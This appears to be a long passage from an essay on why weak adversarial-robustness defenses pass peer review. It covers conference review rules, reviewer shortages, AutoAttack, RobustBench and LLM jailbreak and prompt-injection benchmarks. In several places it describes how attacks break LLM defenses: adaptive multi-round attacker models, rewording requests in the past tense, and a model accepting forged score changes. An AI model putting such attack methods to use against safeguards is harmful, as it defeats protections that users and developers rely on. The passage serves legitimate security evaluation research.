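A team that learns of a new attack during review may want to correct its paper. At ICLR 2026, authors could change nothing between the deadline and the release of the reviews. After that, they could upload revised versions until the end of the discussion, with changes to the title, abstract and contents and an extra page for new results. Software marked the differences from the original, and reviewers and area chairs could ignore excessive changes.

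The team with the filter could therefore add an adaptive test, report that the filter failed it, and claim only that the filter stops existing attacks. Reviewers would then assess the corrected claim. If the team instead retrained the filter on the new attacks, reviewers could ignore the change, and would have good reason to, because the retrained filter would be a new defense that nobody outside the team had attacked.

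NeurIPS lets authors reply to reviews but not revise the paper. Each reply can have up to 10,000 characters. Authors can't attach files, and they can include a link only if a reviewer has asked for code. NeurIPS says the rule against revisions spares authors from revising in a rush. But it also means reviewers base their recommendation on the original claim, even if the authors have since admitted that it is too broad.

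NeurIPS expects authors to update the main text of an accepted paper in response to the reviews. They may also edit the title and abstract, but not substantially. It is unclear whether this rule would allow changing "robust to prompt injection" to "robust to existing prompt injections". Most readers wouldn't notice the change, but it removes the claim about security. At ICML, authors get a reply and one follow-up, each limited to 5,000 characters.

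Authors have also corrected defenses after acceptance, as the honeypot detector's creators did after an attack partially broke it. A conference that allows this can present a defense that its reviewers never assessed.

Only ICLR lets outsiders take part in review. It makes submissions public during review, and anyone with an account can comment under their own name during the discussion. Someone who has broken a defense can therefore post the attack next to the paper before the decision. ICLR stopped public comments on 28 November 2025, 17 days into the discussion, after someone posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. NeurIPS and ICML keep submissions confidential during review, so outsiders can attack a defense only if it is also public elsewhere.

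The open process also helped Athalye, Carlini and Wagner break the ICLR 2018 defenses, but they posted their results three days too late for reviewers to use them.

### Fairness to authors and its cost to readers

Without a concurrent-work rule, a reviewer could reject the filter paper for omitting a preprint that appeared after the team submitted the paper. Even a team that saw the preprint a week before the deadline would have struggled to respond to it, because adapting a strong attack to a new defense takes time and computation. Reviewers could also keep rejecting a paper indefinitely by citing work released since its last revision, and teams with fewer people and computers would find it hardest to keep up.

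The rules also protect researchers who reach the same result independently. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* mentions a paper by Rando and colleagues that identified similar problems in research on language-model robustness at about the same time. Each paper makes the other more credible, and it would be unfair to treat either as unoriginal because the other team was slightly faster. The same protection helps people who break defenses, as with the two similar attacks on *The Odds are Odd*.

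NeurIPS and ICML limit opportunities to abuse the concurrent-work exemption. NeurIPS gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous work, in case the authors copied it. ICML does not let authors use the exemption for their own recent papers.

These arguments justify excusing authors from a comparison, but not leaving readers unaware of a relevant attack. ICLR's program chairs say that peer review also signals credibility to non-experts, who may have to make policy or business decisions based on research they can't assess. A company that reads about a newly accepted defense in January 2026 will probably assume that reviewers considered it secure at that time. It won't know that the authors were allowed to leave out attacks published since July 2025.

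For defense papers, the NeurIPS rule handles concurrent work best. Reviewers should not reject a paper for comparing poorly with work its authors had no time to study, but the authors are still expected to tell readers about that work. Under ICLR's 2026 rule, authors could omit a damaging preprint they knew about, and reviewers could not reject the paper for the omission. The NeurIPS rule is only a partial solution, since authors can meet it by listing the attack as related work without admitting that it might defeat their defense.

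### Do the rules explain the breaks?

A concurrent-work rule could have helped a weak defense get accepted only if a relevant attack was public before the decision and the rule covered that attack. Few of the breaks in the earlier sections meet both conditions.

| Defense | What attackers used to break it | When the method was available |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | Published three days after acceptance |
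| Ensemble diversity | The authors' own type of attack, with more and larger steps | Before submission |
| Sabre | An ordinary gradient attack, then BPDA for the revised version | By 2018, six years before the conference |
| Circuit Breakers | A modified version of an attack the authors had tested | Before submission |
| The twelve defenses of October 2025 | Known methods, adapted to each defense and run with more computation | The ideas before submission, these versions only in October 2025 |

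Thermometer encoding had already received its ICLR decision when the attack that broke it appeared, so its authors could reasonably say they had not known about the attack, and reviewers could not have used it under any rule. The attack methods relevant to ensemble diversity and Sabre were old enough that a two-month window for concurrent work could not excuse failing to use them properly.

According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs*, later tests showed that most of the past decade's defenses without a mathematical guarantee were flawed, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defenses came out. Nasr and colleagues likewise say that carefully applying existing ideas to each defense was enough, and that they did not need a fundamentally new attack.

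Researchers who published a prompt-injection defense in 2024 could have known that a language model can search for better attacks, but they would still have had to build a search for their own defense and pay to run it. It is reasonable to expect a team that claims robustness to try more than a fixed list of old attacks, though not to expect every team to match what fourteen authors from several large companies managed a year later.

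ICLR's exemption for preprints complicates this argument, because it has no age limit. Under the 2026 rule, an existing attack method counts against a weak defense only if a peer-reviewed venue published the method before the cutoff. Projected gradient descent and BPDA meet this condition, since both appeared at leading conferences in 2018. Thompson and Sklar's attack on circuit breakers does not, because they published it as an online post. The exemption could therefore matter more for language models than it did for image classifiers, because people often share new jailbreaks in preprints and posts.

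Circuit Breakers is the only clear case in the earlier tables of a defense whose break became public during conference review. Both July 2024 attacks appeared during NeurIPS's summer review period, but the published paper kept its claim about unseen attacks.

That outcome is equally consistent with reviewers disregarding the attacks because they were recent, not having heard of them, or deciding that they didn't undermine the paper. Both attacks had limits, and circuit breakers did make many attacks harder, so a reviewer who took the two attacks seriously could still have recommended acceptance. Reviewers could have improved the paper without rejecting it by getting the authors to narrow their claim.

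Some new attacks are impossible to try when a defense comes out. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, needed Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker to get results that weaker models had missed. Abolishing concurrent-work rules would not help in such cases, because reviewers can't test a defense with a model that nobody has built.

The rules therefore explain at most a small share of the known breaks. They may have a larger effect on what authors write about recent attacks, which a count of breaks can't measure. Researchers could test this directly with ICLR's public records. They could collect defense papers whose reviewers mentioned a recent attack, then check whether the authors ran it, whether the claims or scores changed, and whether the area chair cited the attack or the concurrent-work rule in the decision. The sample would need to include rejected papers, which ICLR also makes public, because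 accepted papers alone would leave out the cases where an attack had the most influence.

No published study appears to have done this. ICLR 2026 would have been an unusually good case, because reviewers began work on the day the October 2025 preprint appeared. But ICLR reversed every score change made during the discussion, so researchers would have to rely on the comments. ICLR 2027 may give them a better record, because Kurakin and colleagues published their attack before the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

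## Why reviewers accept weak evaluations

Most of the methods that broke published defenses were public before the defense papers were submitted, and the concurrent-work rules did not prevent reviewers from asking for a proper test. Reviewers still recommended many of the defense papers, or at least did not stop them.

In February 2020, after helping to break thirteen defenses, Carlini gave three reasons why weak evaluations get accepted. Testing a defense well is hard, few reviewers can judge whether it was tested well, and authors gain nothing by breaking their own method. He added in an aside that reviewers prefer sweeping claims to modest ones. He was writing from experience and had no data on reviews, but conferences have since published figures showing how short of reviewers they are.

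### Why a weak test is hard to spot

Machine-learning researchers usually run experiments to show that a method works. Testing a defense means trying to make it fail, and Carlini says this way of thinking does not come easily to them. A reviewer's job is harder still, because a failed attack looks the same in a paper whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. To tell which, the reviewer has to work out what a better attack would have done.

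ICLR's program chairs describe correctness as the mostly objective part of reviewing, but say it can take a huge amount of work to verify. Carlini, who had already broken many defenses, took two and a half hours to break the honeypot detector. A reviewer who has never broken a defense would probably need days to break one, and reviewers for ICLR 2026 wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each.

Reviewers also miss or tolerate flaws that can be found without designing an attack. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malicious software. Every paper had at least three of ten common flaws, which include letting information from the test data leak into training and leaving out comparisons with simple methods. Those papers were not about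 defending models, so they don't give a failure rate for defenses.

### The chance of getting no expert

Carlini estimated that each major conference was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers. He argued that with that many, at least a few flawed ones would get in "by pure luck", because none of their reviewers happened to be able to spot the problem.

A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose each reviewer of a defense paper is an expert in testing defenses with probability p, independently of the others, and each paper gets k reviewers. The chance that a paper gets no expert is (1 − p)ᵏ, so out of N papers the expected number without one is

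N × (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table uses N = 75, the middle of Carlini's range. ICLR 2026 submissions received about four reviews each, so k = 4 is realistic. The last column shows the effect of losing one reviewer. The values of p are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Share of reviewers who are experts (p) | Chance that a paper gets no expert (k = 4) | Papers without an expert, of 75 (k = 4) | Same, with k = 3 |
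|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 49 | 55 |
| 25% | 32% | 24 | 32 |
| 50% | 6% | 5 | 9 |
| 60% | 3% | 2 | 5 |

Carlini thought it very likely that one or two papers would be reviewed without enough expertise. His guess was probably too low, because in this model the expected number of papers with no expert reviewer falls to two only if 60% of reviewers are experts. If a quarter are experts, the expected number is 24. If the conference accepted those papers at ICLR's overall 2026 rate of 27%, it would accept six or seven defenses that no expert had reviewed.

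Authors can also resubmit to another conference. When p is 25%, a paper has a 32% chance of avoiding experts at one conference, but a 68% chance of avoiding them at least once in three submissions. A team that ignores an expert's objection and resubmits the same paper will therefore often find reviewers who don't raise it.

Conferences try to match reviewers to papers by topic, which raises p, so the model makes them look worse than they are. Matching may not raise it much, because someone who has published a defense will look like a good match even if they have never broken one. The model also leaves out a problem by treating one expert as enough, since three reviewers who liked the paper can outnumber an expert who objects.

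With p at 25%, experts would write 75 of the 300 reviews of these 75 papers, enough for one per paper. Random assignment gives some papers two or three experts and 24 papers none. A conference could fix this part of the problem without finding new experts if it knew who its experts were and spread them out, since 18 of them could cover all 75 papers at 4.2 reviews each.

### More papers than reviewers can handle

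Submissions have grown a great deal since Carlini's essay. At NeurIPS they rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR submissions rose 68% in one year, from 11,603 for the 2025 conference to 19,525 for 2026, while its reviewer list grew only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. In an October social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) put ICLR 2027 submissions at 60,000. That count is unofficial, but if it is roughly right, the conference needs about 240,000 reviews.

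Conference organizers have few spare reviewers. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) runs a shared reviewing process for conferences on language processing and requires authors to review in return. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, the organizers refused to reduce anyone's share of the reviewing because they could not find volunteers to take over the work, but they offered to waive the penalty for authors who withdrew their papers.

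If submissions grow but the number of experts stays the same, the number of defenses that no expert reads grows faster than submissions do. Imagine that defense submissions double from 75 to 150, and that the conference doubles its reviewers by recruiting people with no experience of attacking defenses. The share of experts falls by half, say from 50% to 25%, and the expected number of defenses that no expert reads rises from 5 to 47. The effect of real growth may be milder, because some of the new reviewers will be good at breaking defenses.

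Part of the strain on reviewers comes from papers whose authors do not review. For about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026, no author served on the reviewing committee. About 40% of these papers had authors who submitted more than one such paper. ICLR rejected a quarter of the group without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The program chairs expected such papers to make up a much larger share of submissions in 2027. They also warn that researchers just starting their careers may not recognize common mistakes in experimental design, and that a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts.

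These figures measure committee membership rather than skill, so they may count authors who know nothing about attacks and miss good attackers. For 2027, ICLR allows an author only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, and no one may appear on more than 20 submissions. To qualify, an author must have published at a major conference in AI, machine learning, computer vision, robotics or language processing. The program chairs don't mention computer security, and they concede that the rule may restrict established researchers who publish in other fields. The rule should still reduce the load on reviewers, including the few who can assess a defense.

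Some reviewers now use AI. At ICML 2026, which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, the organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. The experiment measured the effect of the policies rather than of the models, because 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. It also covered papers on every subject, so we can't tell from it whether a model would help a reviewer notice a weak attack.

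### What authors gain from a weak attack

A team that has spent six months building a defense could use the last three weeks before the deadline to seriously try to break it. If the attempt succeeds, the team has no paper, because, as Carlini put it in 2020, "people don't accept negative results". If it fails, the main result doesn't change. The team could instead spend that time on another dataset or a clearer explanation, which any reviewer would notice.

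Carlini argues that good attacks take time, and that authors with limited time will spend it on what reviewers require. He does not accuse anyone of running a bad test on purpose. A reviewer who can't tell a strong attack from a weak one will give a team that tried hard the same score as one that didn't, so the incentive problem depends partly on the shortage of experts.

Outside researchers have different motives from a defense's author, but they get little academic credit for breaking a single defense. If the author skips a hard test, the defense may never undergo one.

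### Sweeping claims and modest ones

Carlini complained that a defense paper seemed to need high accuracy under every threat model to be accepted. He knew of good papers that assumed a more limited attacker and never got into a conference. But he thought nearly every paper that claimed strong results under all threat models was wrong, so reviewers were asking for results that nobody could honestly deliver.

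Reviewers who prefer high numbers also end up favoring weak tests. Suppose two teams independently invent the same defense, which keeps 30% accuracy against the best possible attack. One team runs a strong attack and reports 32%, while the other runs a weak attack and reports 60%. Reviewers who compare the two papers will think the second defense is nearly twice as good, although only the attacks differ. When many teams compete for a few places, the accepted papers will tend to be the ones that most overstate their defenses' accuracy under attack, even if every author is honest.

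Carlini overstated the point. ICLR 2018 accepted a paper in which Na and colleagues claimed only 16% accuracy under white-box attack, and another in which Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box security. Papers with modest claims could therefore be accepted, at least when they had other things to offer. Carlini also didn't name the good papers that conferences had rejected, so nobody can check how many there were or why reviewers turned them down.

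Reviewers have a fair reason to hesitate over a narrow threat model. Authors can restrict it so much that it excludes every attacker who matters, for example by assuming the attacker has never heard of the defense. Carlini wants the restrictions to be realistic, and he does not let authors choose which attack the attacker uses. To apply that standard, a reviewer has to know which attackers are realistic, which again requires some security experience.

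### What the evaluation guidelines changed

In early 2019, Carlini and many co-authors published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses that ranges from general principles to the settings of individual attacks. It includes simple checks that a reviewer can make by reading a submission. An attack with more computation should do at least as well as one with less. A defense should also fail when the attacker is allowed to change the image without limit, so if it appears to survive, something is wrong with the test.

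More authors began trying adaptive attacks on their defenses, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. The guidelines can't explain the whole increase, because it began before they appeared. The study that broke most of the ICLR 2018 defenses probably contributed as much.

The quality of the attacks improved less than their number. Carlini had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved, but they failed in the same way as before. He was most worried that authors now knew about gradient masking and argued at length that their defenses didn't depend on it, when he says that in every case they did. That is a little too strong, since asymmetrical adversarial training failed mainly because its authors gave their attack the wrong objective. But his observation points to a weakness of any checklist. Authors learn what reviewers will ask and prepare an answer, and a reviewer who isn't an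 expert can see that the answer is there but can't judge it.

The expectation also did not spread evenly to other kinds of defense. *SoK*, the November 2025 survey of backdoor defenses, covered 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, all but two of them from nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI. Only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defense. The survey's introduction describes such tests as almost absent, which its own count contradicts, but reviewers at these conferences still accepted roughly 75 defenses whose authors had not considered such an attacker.

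Most of the papers tested between one and five attacks. The five most popular all date from 2021 or earlier, and the top two, BadNets and Blended, are from 2017. An old attack can still be a fair test of a defense that claims to stop it. But an author who runs only famous attacks has usually designed the defense with those attacks in mind, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against newer ones.

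At security conferences, 67% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, compared with 55% at AI conferences. This difference would make sense if reviewers with a security background asked harder questions, but only 48 of the papers came from security conferences, so it could easily be due to chance. A security conference also accepted Sabre, even though its results were arithmetically impossible.

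Abad and colleagues, who wrote the survey, also tested 15 of the defenses against five existing attacks on three collections of images. On ImageNet, the largest of the three, only one defense stopped the attacks and kept the model accurate. The others let attacks through, ruined the model's accuracy on ordinary images, or didn't finish in time. The researchers used each defense's default settings and admit that this probably made several look worse than they are.

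Their successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, or about 11 days per defense. Preparing and running the study used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. None of the five attacks was designed against a particular defense, so an adaptive test would also have needed human effort. A volunteer reviewer cannot run a similar evaluation in a few weeks.

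### Making tests easier to check

If conferences can't find enough experts, researchers could make defenses easier for everyone else to assess. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues argue for this in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a February 2025 position paper. They blame a decade of poor progress on researchers who pursued better benchmark numbers without testing rigorously, and fear that work on language models will repeat this mistake.

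Part of their complaint is that a typical jailbreak experiment measures several things at once. Researchers collect harmful requests of many kinds, run an attack with a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer with "Sure", and have another model grade whether the answer was harmful. A different grader, or a new version of the same one, can change the result. Some test sets also count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it. A reviewer who sees a final score of 5% can't tell how much of it comes from the defense.

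They propose splitting the problem into smaller ones with clear answers. One experiment might test only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general. Another might train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The researchers know a successful input exists because they planted the trigger. An attack that can't find it is too weak, and its failure against a real defense is little evidence that the defense works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* had already used the same idea to expose a weak attack on image classifiers.

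Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to work on open models that others can rerun, and to build shared leaderboards and testing software. They ask reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code or don't belong to an established framework. This would help non-expert reviewers, but it conflicts with the need for adaptive attacks, which have to be written for each new defense. Schwinn and colleagues still call adaptive attacks crucial. A sensible compromise would be to require public code for every attack but allow attacks that nobody has used before.

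They list several objections to their own proposal, and the best one is that simple tests can miss what attackers really do. Researchers found that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense, or just asking politely, was enough to jailbreak most leading models at the time. People discovered this by experimenting with real systems, and an automated attack on a simplified task would probably have missed it. Testing the model alone also leaves out the filters and monitoring that surround it in commercial systems. Another objection is that models change so fast that results on a small problem may soon be out of date.

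These objections are good reasons to keep testing whole systems. Schwinn and colleagues accept this, since they present simple tests as an addition. Their hidden-key test seems the most useful for reviewing. It lets a reviewer with no experience of attacks see whether the authors' attack can find anything at all, though it doesn't prove that a defense is secure.

### When experts can't tell either

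Carlini's account suggests that conferences with enough expert reviewers would accept far fewer broken defenses. This may be true of image classifiers, where a good white-box attack almost always defeats an undefended model, so an expert knows roughly what a competent test should look like.

There is no such reference point for language models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks often failed even against undefended models. One group got close to 100% success by combining handwritten prompts with automated search, but this took a lot of human work. The check with an unlimited attacker doesn't work here either. The attacker can already write any text and still often fails, so a failed attack doesn't show that the test is faulty.

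Events since then support only part of this view. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses in October 2025 using known ideas, so strong attacks were possible. But they needed several methods, a lot of computation and a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The Google DeepMind experiments of November 2026 are more troubling for reviewers. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts by a group of weaker models, but failed in most scenarios when it attacked itself. An expert who had read only the first result would have seen a perfect score on a careful adaptive test.

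To include this difficulty in the earlier calculation, let q be the chance that an expert who reads a paper notices that its test is too weak. The expected number of weak papers that nobody notices is then N × (1 − pq)ᵏ. Suppose all 75 defense papers have weak tests and q is only 20%. Even if every reviewer were an expert, the four reviewers of each paper would miss the problem in about 31 of the papers on average.

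The difficulty of testing a defense doesn't excuse every acceptance. Nasr and colleagues found that most papers on language-model defenses included no adaptive attack, which a reviewer can see without running anything. It may take a large team to find out whether a filter stops a determined attacker, but a careful reader can notice when a paper claims that it does after testing it on a list of old prompts.

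## How fixed benchmarks affect what looks secure

A reviewer who can't tell a strong attack from a weak one can still compare two defenses if both were tested on the same benchmark. A benchmark can hold the test inputs constant, such as the images to classify or the harmful requests to refuse. It can also fix the attacks, or the threat model, for example by limiting the attacker to a single message. When any of these is fixed, scores can improve even if security doesn't.

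### How scores rise on a fixed test

The attacks in a fixed benchmark are public and never change, so developers can train on them. PIGuard's developers, for example, trained their filter on known attacks, and it stopped old attacks much better than adaptive ones. Training on known attacks can inflate a score even when no one cheats. A developer who reads about a new jailbreak and trains the model to refuse it has fixed a real weakness, but the score rises by more than the model's security does, because a real attacker can reword the jailbreak, while the test prompts stay the same.

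Scores can also rise through selection, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose that n defenses all keep 50% accuracy against the best possible attack. The benchmark's attacks are weaker than that, so they overstate each defense's accuracy by a random amount, anywhere from 0 to 10 points with equal probability. The average score is then 55%, and the expected top score is

50 + 10 × n/(n + 1).

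If researchers tested equally good defenses on the same fixed benchmark, the record score might be 58% with four defenses and 59.5% with twenty. It would keep rising as they submitted more. The winner would be the defense that the benchmark's attacks happened to be least suited to breaking.

A fixed threat model encourages researchers to neglect attacks outside it. If a jailbreak test allows one message per attempt, a team gets no credit for making its model resist a long conversation. Cygnet, for example, resisted automated single-message attacks but not people who could hold a conversation.

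### AutoAttack

Researchers have a standard attack that works well on image classifiers, called AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because researchers were tuning their own attacks badly, including some who had tried to follow the 2019 evaluation guidelines. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images the classifier still gets right. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

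| Attack | How it searches | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Increases the usual measure of classification error | Gradients |
| Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | Increases a measure of error that ignores the scale of the scores, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn | Gradients |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, also with nine target classes | Gradients |
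| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 queries | Output scores only |

Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the limit ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the error, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps, which Croce and Hein fixed at 100. The original test of the ensemble-diversity defense had used poor choices for both the step size and the number of steps.

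The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss deals with the problem that made defensive distillation look secure, which is that very large scores make the gradient of the usual error disappear. Croce and Hein divide one difference between scores by another:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), taking the maximum over the wrong classes i.

Here z_y is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 7 and 3, the DLR loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss unchanged at −200/600, so a defender can't hide the gradient by enlarging the scores. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one chosen wrong class.

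Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models without random components, most of them from papers at leading conferences. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used an attack that took much more computation. The accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model fell only from 47% to 44%. The variety of attacks mattered, since one model had 89% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% against the DLR version.

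Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and said it was not the ultimate attack. An author whose defense passes has ruled out many common mistakes, but still needs to try an attack designed for that defense.

### RobustBench

Later in 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 (an ℓ∞ limit), while a separate leaderboard uses an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet is 4/255. The organizers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the results reported for each defense.

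The RobustBench leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimization loop on each input. Its standard attack, AutoAttack, may overstate the accuracy of such models under attack, and the organizers preferred a reliable test of fewer defenses. A defense missing from the leaderboard could therefore be strong, weak or unsuitable for the test.

RobustBench can also correct its own results. It lists the AutoAttack accuracy alongside the lowest accuracy from any known attack, and the organizers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. AutoAttack also warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, which suggests that the gradients are misleading, as with thermometer encoding.

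The organizers added this warning because of k-Winners Take All, one of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study. The table compares AutoAttack scores with later test results for this defense and for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that removes small variations from a trained network's internal signals.

| Defense | Dataset | AutoAttack | Later test | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | 52.4% claimed by its authors |
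| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% for the same network without it |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% for the same network without it |

AutoAttack had already exposed most of the exaggeration in the k-Winners robustness claim. Croce and colleagues lowered the measured robustness further just by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once. Tramèr and colleagues had designed an attack specifically for the defense that lowered measured robustness even more, but they tested it on a different version.

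MeanSparse shows how selection can distort a leaderboard even when the errors are small. On AutoAttack alone, it would lead RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table by 1.57 points. A test combining Auto-PGD with BPDA, a 2018 method for getting around misleading gradients, cut its accuracy by 2.18 points, leaving it slightly below the network it was supposed to improve. The same happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. AutoAttack's warning flagged neither result, so the errors went undetected until someone ran a suitable attack.

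The top CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit in April 2026 had 73.71% accuracy under attack. It came from an ICML 2024 paper and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. The leading model in 2021 had 66.56%, and Madry and colleagues' original method had scored 44% under AutoAttack. No published attack has lowered the top model's figure, so most of the nearly 30-point increase is probably real. The best models still use forms of adversarial training, which leaves the gradients available to attackers. A fixed test is most trustworthy for defenses of this kind.

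The increase applies only to small changes to these images. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. *VanillaBench* adds that RobustBench lists only robust models, so readers can't see how much accuracy these models lose on unaltered images. This loss has shrunk but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, where the most robust model labels about 75% of unaltered images correctly.

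### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo

Researchers testing language models also share benchmarks, but these were built for several purposes. HarmBench, which was designed to compare attack methods and measure how reliably models refuse, provides harmful requests, automated attacks and a model that grades the answers. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) count 18 attack methods and 33 models in HarmBench but say it neglects defenses.

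JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, standard threat models and a public collection of successful attack prompts, meant to help others reproduce results. AgentDojo, the simulated office in which Nasr and colleagues ran their contest, is designed to let researchers add their own tasks, defenses and attacks, including adaptive ones.

Defense papers often test against only a benchmark's ready-made attacks and report a low success rate as evidence of security. JailbreakBench's published prompts are useful for checking someone else's experiment, but against a new defense they are a static set of attacks that other people optimized against other models. A team using AgentDojo can write new attacks in the same environment. Nasr and colleagues did this, keeping the tasks and changing only the attacks, and got past defenses that had stopped all of AgentDojo's static attacks.

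Even two papers that use the same requests may not have comparable results, because their graders can differ. HarmBench uses a model trained for grading, while JailbreakBench uses a general language model to judge whether an answer is safe. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports a human evaluation in which automatic graders were found to overstate attack success by up to 213%. At that rate, an attack that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed 31% of the time, making the defense look worse than it is.

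A May 2026 survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security. This survey is separate from the backdoor survey described earlier.) Xu and colleagues say that 20 of the 28 judged attacks only by success rate, although their comparison table seems to show 18. According to the table, none measured how consistently an attack works, and only five checked whether a defense left the model useful. A defense that replaced every answer with a polite, empty one would score perfectly on the other 23.

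### Letting the attacker respond

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that fixes the tasks and the number of attempts but lets the attacker respond to the defense. It has 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or deciding whether to accept a research paper. A language model writes an attack, receives the defending model's answer, and tries again for up to 15 rounds. The defending model starts each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

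Three models attacked one another and themselves in 945 contests, five for each scenario and pair of models. The table shows how often attackers succeeded against each model. The last two columns come from a larger test of two scenarios, with 60 contests per model in each.

| Defending model | After 1 round | Within 15 rounds | Protecting a password | Reviewing a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 50% | 0% |
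| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 5% | 43% |

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a 15-round limit also understates what a persistent attacker could do.

The gap between one round and 15 comes partly from how Jain and colleagues designed the scenarios. During development, they revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which favors tasks where the first attempt fails. Their comparison on three scenarios is a better test of adaptation. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36, although they also had 15 attempts, so repetition alone did not have the same effect as learning from each failure.

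They also saved the messages from 62 successful contests as a fixed set of attacks and replayed them unchanged. The messages worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked against, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. A team that tested a new model with attacks recorded on an older one could easily mistake a similar drop for better security.

The choice of scenarios can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 looks much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro at protecting a password but much stronger at reviewing a paper, where Gemini accepted forged changes to the reviewers' scores. A benchmark with only one of these tasks would show a clear but misleading winner. The threat model also affects how secure a model looks. On three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts, but in 31% when it did.

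### A standard attack for language models

Limbach and colleagues want to create a standard attack for testing jailbreak defenses, as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. They say no existing attack is reliable, affordable and usable on any defense without access to its internals. In their method, an attacking model writes prompts, the target answers them, and a grading model scores the answers. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write prompts that get high-scoring answers. The method needs no changes for a new defense, and on most of the models they tested, it beat the other attacks they tried.

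Limbach and colleagues call their attack "adapting" and reserve "adaptive" for attacks that people design against a particular defense. An adapting attack learns from the target's answers but starts without information about how the defense works. That information can help a lot, as it did in Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON. A standard adapting attack would therefore be a better minimum test than a list of old prompts, but it would not replace an attack designed for the defense.

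It also has less of a track record than AutoAttack had in 2020. Limbach and colleagues tested two families of open models, three training defenses, an added detector and one commercial service. Their attacking model could learn to fool the grader without producing anything harmful, so they checked its results with a second grader and with people.

### The MLCommons benchmark

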